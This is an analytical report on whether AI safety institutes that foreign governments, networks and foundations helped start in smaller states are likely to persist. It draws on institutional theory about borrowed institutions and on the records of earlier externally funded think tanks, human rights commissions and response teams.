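# Whether externally seeded AI safety institutions take root in smaller states

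## What these institutions are and how outsiders started them

An AI safety institute is a body, either part of a government or mandated by one, that tests advanced AI systems and develops the science of testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Foreign governments, an international network and philanthropic funders have since helped start similar bodies and AI safety research groups in countries where no company trains the most capable models. Some may close when the first grant ends or the founding official leaves, some may become ordinary parts of the host state, and some may continue mainly as a name on a list of participants.

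### What an institute does

The design for these institutes came from the UK, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into the AI Safety Institute by November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. All three are technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None has regulatory powers, so an institute of this kind can test a model and publish its findings but cannot order a company to change or withdraw the model. The European Union's AI Office does comparable testing but also regulates the EU market.

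Most of the work is evaluation, meaning structured testing of an AI model or system for its capabilities, safety properties or risks. An evaluator picks a risk, such as help with a cyberattack, writes tasks that would reveal it, runs the model on them, scores the answers and interprets the scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what this requires besides expertise: computing power, access to the model, test data, software for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of it available. The paper calls control over these resources infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. A country can take part in a test without having either kind of authority.

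AI safety institutes are typically small. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the typical annual budget at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. It puts the UK's budget far above the rest, at about £50 million a year. The institutes also sit in different kinds of organisation, with the American one in a standards agency, the British one in a ministry and the Singaporean one in a university.

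### Why a country without a frontier lab might want one

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Nearly all countries lack one, but people there use the models anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these states must govern models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles before the model reaches other countries. Testing is one of the few things these governments can do, since it requires access to the model but no jurisdiction over the company.

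Advocates have also given more practical reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that an Indian institute could supply expertise, prevent burdensome regulation and make it easier to operate across international markets. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continental institute that would secure advanced computing to test frontier models and promote African priorities in global discussions. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing and data.

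Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warned that an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication, and suggested that regional institutes could each represent many countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the institutes' mandates cover frontier models and dangers such as biological and cyber risk or loss of control, while the largest gap in accountability in the Global South concerns AI already in use. That describes the founding mandates fairly but fits the later work less well, since Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint test in 2025. Even a test of the right risks may change little. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings, which suggests that a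 small country gains knowledge from an institute and perhaps a voice.

### The network from 2024 to 2026

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The parties declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. They listed possible activities for it, such as sharing information about models or creating tests together, but did not bind anyone to carry them out. The UK government announced that the network would bring together publicly backed institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute".

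The membership then changed. In September, the US government announced the first meeting in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. The announcement invited experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", which left room for a country with no institute. Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, became the last founding member, while Germany and Italy were now represented only through the European Union.

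The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as first chair. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries "at all levels of development". The United States also had broader motives. Allen and Adamson had recommended the network partly as a way to extend US leadership, because the practices it shaped would mainly affect US companies.

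Within seven months the network's chair had changed course. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay within NIST and continue testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks only partly supports this reading, because much of the testing survived. The clause about foreign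 regulation probably mattered more to the network's smaller members, because the body that had convened them was now instructed to resist rules they might write.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, as the British government reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The British institute was by then the AI Security Institute, so the word "safety" no longer appeared in the names of the network or either of its leading members. The British release emphasized rigorous measurement and public trust, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's aims in the network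 as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance on best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch.

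### Three channels from outside

A body is externally seeded if it started mainly because of money, an invitation, staff time or an institutional model from outside the country. Outside help has come by three routes.

Foreign governments are the first group of outsiders. At the San Francisco launch, the United States set aside $3.8 million for that fiscal year, through its aid agency USAID, to build capacity for safe and responsible AI in partner countries. The money was for research and deployment as well as training. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) does not name any recipients, so it is evidence that the United States intended to seed institutions, but not that any particular institution resulted.

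The network's invitation works differently, because it can reach a government that has not yet founded an institute. Kenya is the clearest example. In October 2024, a month before the first meeting, Allen and Adamson noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would found one. An invitation requires little of the sender, but it gives a government a reason to name someone who can attend.

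Foundations mostly fund groups outside government. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research group that began work in early 2024, lists a Gates Foundation project on generative AI and development in its first-year report. A year later its work included an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Foundations also pledged money at the San Francisco launch, including $3 million from the Knight Foundation, but it was for research on AI-generated images, text and sound rather than for new institutes.

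The routes can overlap, and a country can borrow the model but fund the institute itself. Singapore put $37 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before any AI safety institute existed, and in May 2024 it designated that centre as its institute. The British model and the network gave the existing centre a new purpose.

### Which countries count as smaller states

In this report, a smaller state is a country of any population that has no frontier lab and little leverage over existing ones. For the first condition, we follow Schwab and colleagues, who count a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model above the threshold in a Californian law, 10^26 computing operations. Canada and France are close calls because Cohere and Mistral AI both train general-purpose models, but both companies fall below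 the threshold on estimated computing power. Our condition on leverage is narrower than theirs, since their "AI middle-powers" include the European Union, whose market and laws give it some influence over developers abroad.

Singapore and Kenya are the most important cases for judging whether these institutes take root. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* counts them as the network's only members from the Global South. Singapore joined with a funded centre, Kenya with only an invitation. Canada and Australia are useful comparisons because both are rich countries without a frontier lab, and both signed in Seoul. Canada's government pledged C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, so a shortage of domestic money is a poor explanation for how that institute turned out. If institutes in such countries also remain weak, the cause may be distance from frontier AI development more than poverty.

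India is a borderline case. It has no frontier lab on this test and is not a member of the network, but it has a very large market and a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission. PIB, the government's press office, reports state support for 500 doctoral scholars and 5,000 postgraduates in AI. India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), a government account, describes a session there on how developing economies might shape safety standards together. India's ability to convene other countries gives it some leverage. Chinmaya IAS's *Designing India’s AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a briefing for civil-service candidates, places India's planned institute within the IndiaAI Mission, so it is doubtful that outsiders seeded it.

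### How to tell whether a body has taken root

Six markers serve for the comparison. They are this reference's own working criteria, and neither the network nor any government has adopted them.

| Marker | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law, decree or formal mandate that names the body | A mention in a speech or strategy |
| Budget line | Recurring money from the host country | A foreign grant or a single pledge |
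| Permanent staff | People with a lasting post at the body | Officials on loan for a meeting |
| Agenda of its own | Work the body chose for domestic reasons | Tasks that a funder or the network assigned |
| Output without the seeder | Tests, tools or papers finished without the seeder's money or staff | A contribution to work that others led |
| Survival | Continued operation after a change of government or main funder | Continued membership of the network |

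Unlike this report, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource under the evaluator's own control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. That is sensible for deciding who controls a particular test, but too generous for judging what happens in the year after the grant ends. Few private research groups could expect a statute or a line in the state budget, so for them the nearest equivalents are registration in the country and income from more than one foreign funder.

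A body is persistent if it still operates after the first grant, summit or founding official has gone. It is domestically owned if the host country pays for it, gives it a legal basis and sets its agenda; all three are required. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the country plans to host a second international scientific exchange on AI safety. Plans like this are evidence about who sets the agenda. A demonstrative body signals commitment to outsiders but does little work of its own, so it fails on agenda and independent output, whatever its legal status.

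The United States is not a smaller state, but its institute shows why the markers need separate scores. The institute began under an executive order, and in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies asking Congress to put it into law. It then survived a change of government but lost its old mission. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would require by statute a centre for AI at NIST. So a body can survive without a law of its own, but a new minister can then change its purpose by announcement.

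An institute can also survive without doing real work. One that consists of a title, one official and a travel budget costs almost nothing to keep, and closing it would embarrass the government at the next meeting, so it could last for years without testing anything. Development scholars call this pattern isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function. A busy research group on a two-year grant, by contrast, may disappear despite a good record. The network's unchanged list of ten members is therefore weak evidence of which ones do any testing.

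Many scores will have to stay open. The network is two years old, and a body that has not yet faced a change of government or funder cannot yet be scored on survival. Where no public document shows a budget or staff list, the right entry is "unknown", because governments do not publish everything they pay for.

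## What institutional theory predicts about borrowed institutions

A government can copy a foreign institution for reasons that have little to do with whether the copy will work. Sociologists have mostly studied why governments copy institutions, while lawyers and development economists have studied what happens afterwards. Nearly all of this theory concerns school systems, commercial codes and ministries, but its predictions can be tested against the record of AI institutes.

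### Why governments copy

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as their managers try to improve them. They described three processes. In coercive copying, an organisation that depends on another for money or permission takes the form the other expects. In mimetic copying, managers who are unsure what their goal requires, or how the technology works, imitate an organisation that seems to be succeeding. In normative copying, people with the same training and professional contacts carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

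None of these processes requires evidence that the copied form works. A smaller state considering an AI safety institute in 2024 was exposed to all of them, because a few foreign organisations held the money and the access to models, nobody had settled how to test a frontier model, and the people who knew most about it formed a small professional community. But the processes should lead to different outcomes. A body that copied under financial pressure has less reason to keep the form once the money stops, while trained evaluators may keep evaluating in whatever office employs them.

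Graziadei's *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* makes a related distinction between imposition and prestige. Law that rests on force often disappears when the force does. A country that copies a law out of admiration manages the change itself, and the people who drafted the original may hardly know it is happening. Singapore's decision to designate a centre it already funded as its AI safety institute looks more like prestige than pressure.

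Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue in *World Society and the Nation-State* that governments mostly enact worldwide models of what a proper state does and which agencies it has. If explorers found an unknown society on an island, they suggest, one could forecast without knowing its history that it would soon have ministries, a census, economic statistics and a seat at the United Nations. Their real cases are less tidy but support the same argument. Women's enrolment in universities rose everywhere in about the same period, despite large differences in wealth and religion. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education agency, chose to report school enrolment in blocks of six, three and three years. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

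The islanders would find it easier to create a ministry of education than to build schools. Meyer and colleagues call this gap between form and practice decoupling. In their account, a government that cannot build an organisation writes a plan for it instead, and if it cannot plan, it puts the principle into its constitution. When the plans fail, cynicism spreads, and the main result is more planning. A national AI strategy that promises an institute would be an example of such a plan.

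If this account is right, AI safety institutes should spread quickly, with little regard to whether states need them. The network has not grown since its launch, which falls short of that prediction, although a state can found an institute without joining the network.

### When the form replaces the function

Meyer and colleagues treat decoupling largely as a side effect of copying, whereas Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, treat it as a technique for keeping an aid relationship going. They argue that isomorphic mimicry serves to "camouflage a persistent lack of function". Donors can see a new law, office or organisation chart far more easily than they can see whether an administration works, so they reward what they can see, and governments supply more of it. In this account, donors and governments both stay engaged in reform but rarely achieve any.

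This explanation applies only if outsiders reward appearances, with money or standing. Mimicry brings little reward where outsiders inspect the work itself, so it is more likely in a network that only holds meetings than in one whose members have to run tests and show each other the results.

Pritchett and colleagues also describe premature load bearing, in which outsiders routinely expect far too much of a young system. The system predictably fails, which undermines local learning, the legitimacy of the change and the support of the politicians it needs. A new five-person unit would be in this position if its sponsors expected it to assess frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks within a year.

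In an earlier paper the same three writers called the resulting stagnation a capability trap. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a commentary for people who work in aid, concluded from that paper that governance very rarely improves quickly. In the 2012 paper, Pritchett and colleagues estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will take many decades to reach India's administrative capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. Those are extrapolations for entire administrations, though, and a state with a weak civil service can still run one competent office. A handful of evaluators is probably easier to protect than a police force.

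Mimicry is also hard to detect early. In its first year, an office that will never test anything looks much like one that has not yet learned how. To tell them apart, we need a measure of how an institution functions that doesn't rely on its formal structure. Such a measure exists for legal systems.

### The transplant effect

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, final draft 2001, published 2003) compares 49 non-socialist countries. It argues that people who understand a law will use it and will want courts and agencies that enforce it. Judges and lawyers can then develop the law to meet that demand. If a law makes no sense locally, people ignore it or apply it in ways its drafters never intended. They come to distrust the institutions behind it, and demand falls further.

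Ten of the countries, among them the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the United States, count as origins because they developed their modern legal order largely at home. The other 39 are transplants, which received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. A transplant is receptive if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- *Adaptation.* The country changed the foreign law to fit local conditions, or at least made an informed choice among alternatives. Japan's drafters began with French models, settled mainly on German ones and left room for local custom.
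- *Familiarity.* The population already knew the basic principles of the law. English settlers brought English law to Australia with them.

Colombia met neither condition. It copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and made few changes, with no sign that anyone had considered how those changes would affect business. In all, Berkowitz and colleagues coded 11 transplants as receptive and 28 as unreceptive.

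They call the effectiveness of legal institutions legality. To measure it they took five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten: efficiency of the judiciary, rule of law, absence of corruption, low risk of expropriation and low risk of contract repudiation. They merged the five by principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation, here 84.6 percent of it. A regression that dropped statistically insignificant variables one at a time then gave this equation:

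legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 (French legal family) + 4.27 (OECD member)

Each variable in brackets is 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if it does not. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich states. The equation accounts for 74 percent of the variation in legality. Other things equal, unreceptive transplants scored about three points lower, which is 70 percent of a standard deviation, and countries with French law scored 48 percent of a standard deviation lower. The equation has no separate term for receptive transplants because their legality was statistically indistinguishable from that of the origins.

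So foreign origin was not in itself the handicap, and even coercion did not rule out a good result. The Netherlands received the French codes when France annexed it in 1810, kept them provisionally after 1815, and replaced them in 1838 with a Dutch codification on the French model. The Netherlands counts as receptive on both conditions.

The data also show the gap between form and function that Meyer and colleagues would expect. On an index of how well the written law protects shareholders, origins and transplants had the same average, 3.00. On creditor protection, the unreceptive transplants averaged 2.58 against 2.00 for the origins, a difference that could easily be chance. The unreceptive transplants' statutes were about as good as the origins', but their legal institutions worked much worse.

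Berkowitz and colleagues found that unreceptive transplantation affected income only through legality. It lowered national income per head by an estimated 63 percent or so (about −1.0 on the natural logarithm). Colombia's income per head was $1,400 in 1994, and under the model it would have been about $3,785 had the country borrowed receptively. The effect on legality held in several checks. Recoding Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half receptive increased the size of the coefficient from −3.02 to −3.47. With a different set of governance ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the shortfall was 87 percent of a standard deviation.

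### How far the regression can be trusted

Even a correlation this strong does not establish that the manner of borrowing caused the difference, and the control for OECD membership makes the estimate more fragile than it looks. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey) belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, and only three of the other 21 countries (Argentina, Chile and Israel) did not. With membership held constant, the estimate depends heavily on those seven countries. It could be biased in either direction. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that unreceptive borrowing may itself have made it hard for countries to enter the OECD, in which case the coefficient understates the harm.

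Familiarity is also a problematic variable, because in Australia, Canada and New Zealand it came with mass migration from Europe, and the migrants brought money, skills and political habits as well as their law. The economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson trace today's institutions to where Europeans settled, and their explanation would fit much of the same data. Adaptation is closer to something a reformer could choose. But scholars had to code it from legal histories long after it was clear which countries had prospered, and Berkowitz and colleagues had no data on how well each legal order worked before the foreign law arrived.

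Causation may also run from wealth to law. In *Rethinking the "Law and Finance" Paradigm*, Pistor (2009) noted that law typically lags behind markets, so better investor protection tends to be a response to growth and the crises that come with it. Pistor was criticizing a rival school that credits English common law with producing large financial markets, but the objection also applies to the income estimate in the joint paper, where legality and income per head have a correlation of 0.91. Pistor still held that wholesale transplants are less likely than home-grown systems to rest on shared norms. Graziadei likewise thinks the character of the transfer seems to matter more than the content of the law, but warns that the economic indicators in such studies are poor.

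The coding also fits some members of the AI network badly. Berkowitz and colleagues class Canada and Australia as receptive, and Kenya and Singapore as unreceptive. Yet Pritchett and colleagues use Singapore as their benchmark for a capable state. An average over 49 legal systems, based on events of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, cannot predict what will happen to one office. The mechanism is more useful, because anyone can ask whether someone in the country adapted a new institute and whether anyone there uses it.

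### What adaptation consists of

The regression treats adaptation as either present or absent. *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya's study of regional diplomacy in Southeast Asia, describes the process, which Acharya calls norm localization. Local actors reframe a foreign idea, remove what conflicts with their existing beliefs, and attach the rest to a practice they already value. They are most likely to do this when the idea strengthens their own institutions without threatening their identity. Southeast Asian governments accepted a version of cooperative security, which suited their habit of informal consultation, but resisted humanitarian intervention, which violated their rule of non-interference.

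Acharya's account gives local people a larger part than world society theory does. It also changes what counts as success, because a localized institution may no longer resemble the original. Some adaptations make an import work better, as Graziadei notes, while others reflect resistance or historical accident. An AI institute that turns into a team for testing bank chatbots might have localized successfully or quietly abandoned its founding purpose. The answer depends on whether the team's tests are any good and whether the banks have to take notice of them.

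### How a copy can come to work

Many borrowed institutions have taken hold, and some began as plain imitation. Seidler (2014), in *When do institutional transfers work?*, raises this as an objection to the transplant effect and looks for an explanation in Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria. Berkowitz and colleagues' sample includes one such case, Mexico, which copied the Spanish commercial code in 1854 without adapting it. Within about twenty years, Mexico had written a civil code that drew on various foreign models and on lessons from legal practice, and it later revised the commercial code as well.

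The reasons for keeping an institution can also change after its founding. Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, studied why developing countries adopt intellectual property rules that go against their interests. They found that coercion tends to start the process, then fades and is largely replaced by other mechanisms, including socialization. This counts against the expectation that a body set up under pressure will lapse once the pressure ends. However, the study covers adoption, and a country can keep a rule on its books for decades without applying it.

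Meyer and colleagues describe how an agency founded to satisfy outsiders may gain supporters at home. Many states set up environmental protection agencies under world pressure, and these agencies then fostered engineering firms, planning offices and activist groups with a stake in environmental policy. When a government publicly endorses a goal, its critics can also quote that endorsement and call on allies abroad. Similarly, an AI institute founded for a summit might train testers and interest a consumer regulator, and both would then object if the ministry let the institute lapse.

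Here the foothold argument and the theory of mimicry contradict each other. On the foothold view, an official body gives reformers leverage even if its founders were insincere. Pritchett and colleagues would expect the new body to relieve the pressure for reform, because the government can point to it and carry on as before. The outcome probably depends largely on how much the body does. An agency that hires people, buys services and answers enquiries creates a group of people with a stake in its survival, but a single official with a title creates hardly any such support. Meyer and colleagues use environmental agencies as an illustration and do not estimate how often such a foothold leads to real work.

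### Two invented units

In a hypothetical example, two countries each set up an AI evaluation unit with five staff, the same mandate and the same job titles. Each unit costs $500,000 a year, nearly all of it for salaries. For the first 24 months, a foreign grant pays $400,000 a year towards Unit A, and the host government pays the rest. A line in the national budget covers all of Unit B's costs. If nobody replaces the grant, Unit A will have $100,000 a year from month 25, enough for one person.

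| Account | Unit A (grant) | Unit B (budget line) | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive copying | Works to the funder's template, then shrinks or changes course | Grows to resemble other offices of its ministry | Tasks and reports change when the payer changes |
| World society | Keeps its name, perhaps with help from another outsider | Keeps its name, with practice well short of the mandate | Units survive whoever pays and whether or not anyone needs them |
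| Isomorphic mimicry | One official stays on to attend meetings | Full staff, few finished tests | Activity clusters around summits and donor reviews |
| Transplant effect | Outlives the grant if domestic agencies use its tests | Loses its function if they do not | Domestic use predicts survival better than funding does |
| Norm localization | Joins an older body, possibly under a new name | Takes up a problem its ministry already had | Local officials rewrite the mandate for their own purposes |

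Checking whether the units still exist in month 25 would reveal very little. Unit A might survive because another foundation funded it, because one official kept the title, or because the central bank had come to rely on its fraud tests and took over the salaries. Only the last reason would suggest that anyone in the country needs the unit. Every theoretical account predicts that Unit B will survive, at least in name, so its survival would not favor any of them.

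The most informative case would be one in which domestic regulators regularly ask Unit A for tests and act on the results, while Unit B has more funding but nobody at home asks it for anything. If funding is what matters, Unit B should be stronger after three years. If the transplant effect also applies to small technical offices, some domestic agency should pay to keep Unit A open, while Unit B gradually turns to writing reports for meetings abroad. If Unit A closes despite steady demand, the host state's poverty would explain this better than the way it borrowed the institution.

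Distinguishing a foothold from mimicry requires watching the same unit over time. Both theories allow for a first year with no domestic requests. On the foothold view, requests should then rise as people the unit has trained move into other agencies and ask for its help, while under mimicry they should stay near zero however many meetings the unit attends. Given the slow pace that Pritchett and colleagues describe, a lack of requests after 12 months is weak evidence of mimicry, but a lack after five years would be hard to reconcile with the foothold view. Governments seldom publish lists of such requests, so the closest public evidence is a decision by another domestic body, such as a regulator's warning or a purchasing rule, that relies on a test the unit ran.

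## How earlier externally seeded institutions fared

The first AI safety institutes are three years old, too young to show how such institutions fare over the long term. Four older kinds of institution that outsiders funded or promoted have longer records: policy research institutes, national human rights institutions, computer emergency response teams, and nuclear regulators in states building their first power reactor. There is an independent evaluation of the research institutes, and a peer-reviewed study and a public register of grades for the human rights institutions. Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for the response teams or the new nuclear regulators.

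### Ten years of grants for think tanks

The Think Tank Initiative, managed by Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), funded policy research institutes in Africa, Asia and Latin America from 2008 to 2019. IDRC's *How 10 years of support has made African think tanks stronger* lists the other donors as the Gates and Hewlett foundations, the British and Norwegian aid agencies and, in the first phase, the Dutch government. The budget was well over C$200 million. Most of the support was core funding, which an institute may spend on salaries, buildings or research of its own choosing, whereas a project grant pays for one agreed piece of work.

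The Think Tank Initiative mostly strengthened existing institutes, some of them hardly more than start-ups, which is easier than founding new ones. *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) counts 43 grantees in 20 countries, while IDRC's *Think Tank Initiative* gives 48 for the second phase alone. The evaluators followed 13 institutes through three rounds of interviews and also interviewed the directors of all 43. They had no usable numerical baseline and relied heavily on the institutes' own assessments of their research quality and policy influence.

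Evaluators could classify 40 of the 43 grant-funded institutes. Half had grown quickly or changed substantially, a third had consolidated their position, and the remaining sixth or so had used the money to survive. On Think Tanks' *Core funding unexpected (negatives)* reports that many grantees claimed they would otherwise have had to close or find another business model. The evaluation ended when the grants did, so it does not show how many institutes were still open one or five years later.

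The nearest substitute is a set of risk ratings by IDRC. Over ten years of unusually flexible funding, four of the 43 institutes moved to a lower level of risk, four moved to a higher one and 35 stayed at the same level. Christoplos and colleagues suggest that an unchanged rating may count as success, because other donors were cutting back at the same time. That is a reasonable defence of the programme, but only four institutes improved their rating.

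The institutes knew from the start that the grants would stop after ten years. The donors had no real plan for what would follow, partly because they had expected other funders to copy the model, and few did. In Latin America, aid fell as countries reached middle-income status. Donors in Africa withdrew from pooled funds, and some in South Asia hired international consulting firms for work that local institutes might have done.

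When the programme ended, most institutes had maintained their total revenue, but more of it came from short projects that did not cover administrative costs. Some were already returning to consultancy and losing permanent senior staff. The grants had also given a few institutes in hostile political settings some protection, which presumably ended when the donors left.

The most secure institutes had generally been secure before 2008, often because they had an endowment. The Institute of Policy Studies in Sri Lanka left its endowment untouched during the grant years, and by the end the fund could cover all its core operating costs. Another grantee told the evaluators that it too would have had an endowment if it had started building one at the beginning.

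The initiative's attempts to create networks mostly failed. Its 11 Latin American grantees formed an association in 2010, and the association's secretariat organised seven training modules in 2016. By 2018 the association was largely inactive and had no funds of its own, and some members doubted that it had "any real existence". A West African network launched in 2015 gained little momentum. Southern Voice, which brought institutes together around the UN's development goals, did better, as did partnerships that institutes chose for themselves, often using money from their core grants. The Latin American members had differed too much in skills and priorities to want the same training, and a network that includes both Kenya and the United Kingdom could easily have the same problem.

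The best-documented collapse in a grantee's funding came later, and the host government caused it. The Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, founded in 1973, was one of the 13 institutes that the evaluators studied closely. In February 2023 India suspended its licence to receive foreign donations. Rajpurohit (2023), in *Layoffs, pay cuts*, reported that the centre had lost 75 percent of its receipts and cut its staff by the same proportion. DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* described six months of unpaid salaries. The government cancelled the licence in January 2024, and the centre told reporters that it had complied fully with the law, according to Dawn. The centre survived, and its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) lists research initiatives, funded projects and staff. But it was a famous institute, about fifty years old, and a two-year-old AI group would probably not survive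 losing three-quarters of its income.

### Human rights institutions and their grades

A national human rights institution is a state body, usually a commission or an ombudsman, that monitors abuses and advises the government. In 1993 the United Nations adopted standards for such bodies, the Paris Principles, which cover their independence, mandate and membership. Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, count such institutions in almost 120 countries. The UN provides the template and some practical help, but the host state normally funds the institution. According to GANHRI's *62nd session of the Human Rights Council*, the UN human rights office helped 37 countries set up or strengthen an institution in a recent reporting period, despite severe funding cuts.

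These bodies belong to the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), whose accreditation committee gives an A for full compliance with the Paris Principles and a B for partial compliance. Institutions with an A may speak in the UN Human Rights Council. The United Nations (2024) also links accreditation to a Sustainable Development Goal indicator, which gives governments another reason to care about the grade.

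GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 bodies with A status and 27 with B status as of 20 November 2024. It records only two dissolutions without a successor, in Afghanistan after the Taliban takeover and in Niger after the 2023 coup. Several other bodies closed because new ones replaced them. The chart is not a full survival study, since it omits institutions that never applied for accreditation, but it suggests that governments rarely abolish a human rights institution once they have one, though losing A status is more common.

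| What happened | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Committee recommended a B, but the institution kept its A | Ecuador, Greece, Luxembourg, Malaysia, Nepal (twice), Rwanda |
| Fell from A to B, then regained the A | Burundi, Cameroon, Honduras, Mauritania, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
| Fell from A to B and still had a B in November 2024 | Algeria, Azerbaijan, Hungary, Nicaragua, Panama, Senegal, Venezuela |
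| Lost accreditation altogether | Myanmar, Niger, Russia |

Of the 20 institutions in the first three rows, 13 held an A in November 2024. Sri Lanka's institution recovered in less than two years, while Honduras's took eight. These histories are consistent with the idea that a bad grade pushes governments to repair an institution, but they don't prove it, because a new government might have made the same repairs anyway. Recoveries also don't always last. Burundi's institution regained its A in 2021, but the committee again recommended a B in 2024.

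The chart is a poor guide to what the weaker bodies are doing now, because it shows no review after March 2015 for 12 of the 27 bodies graded B, including those in Tunisia, Congo and the Maldives. Any of these 12 might have improved a good deal since its last review, or might hardly function, and still have the same grade.

The evidence is somewhat encouraging about whether an A means that an institution is effective. Linos and Pegram combined statistical analysis with case studies and found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and in countries changing regime. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. These findings count against the strongest version of isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution's outward form does little except please foreigners.

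Part of the effect could still come from selection, if governments willing to tolerate a strong watchdog also write it a better law. That explanation looks weak in Peru. Its ombudsman's office is based on the 1993 constitution and a 1995 law, both from the presidency of Alberto Fujimori, who had dissolved congress in 1992. The office received an A in 1999 and kept it at every review up to 2022.

A grade also may not reflect a large loss of capacity. Linos and Pegram cite a 2012 newspaper report that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission had lost half its workforce. The commission kept its A grade at its next review, in 2015.

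### Response teams and reactor regulators

A computer emergency response team collects reports of attacks, warns others who may be at risk and helps victims recover. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, with American defence money, after a self-copying program had spread across the early internet. The International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and established national teams have since helped poorer countries plan, equip and train their own. Well over 100 countries now have a national team, but that total includes both home-grown teams and those that outsiders started, so it doesn't show what happened to the externally started teams after their sponsors left.

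These teams are likely to find work because banks, ministries and telephone companies suffer attacks regardless of who paid for the team's servers, and they can benefit from reporting them. A team that nobody trusts will soon stop receiving reports. It may still keep its website and its place in international directories, so a count of national teams probably overstates how many handle attacks.

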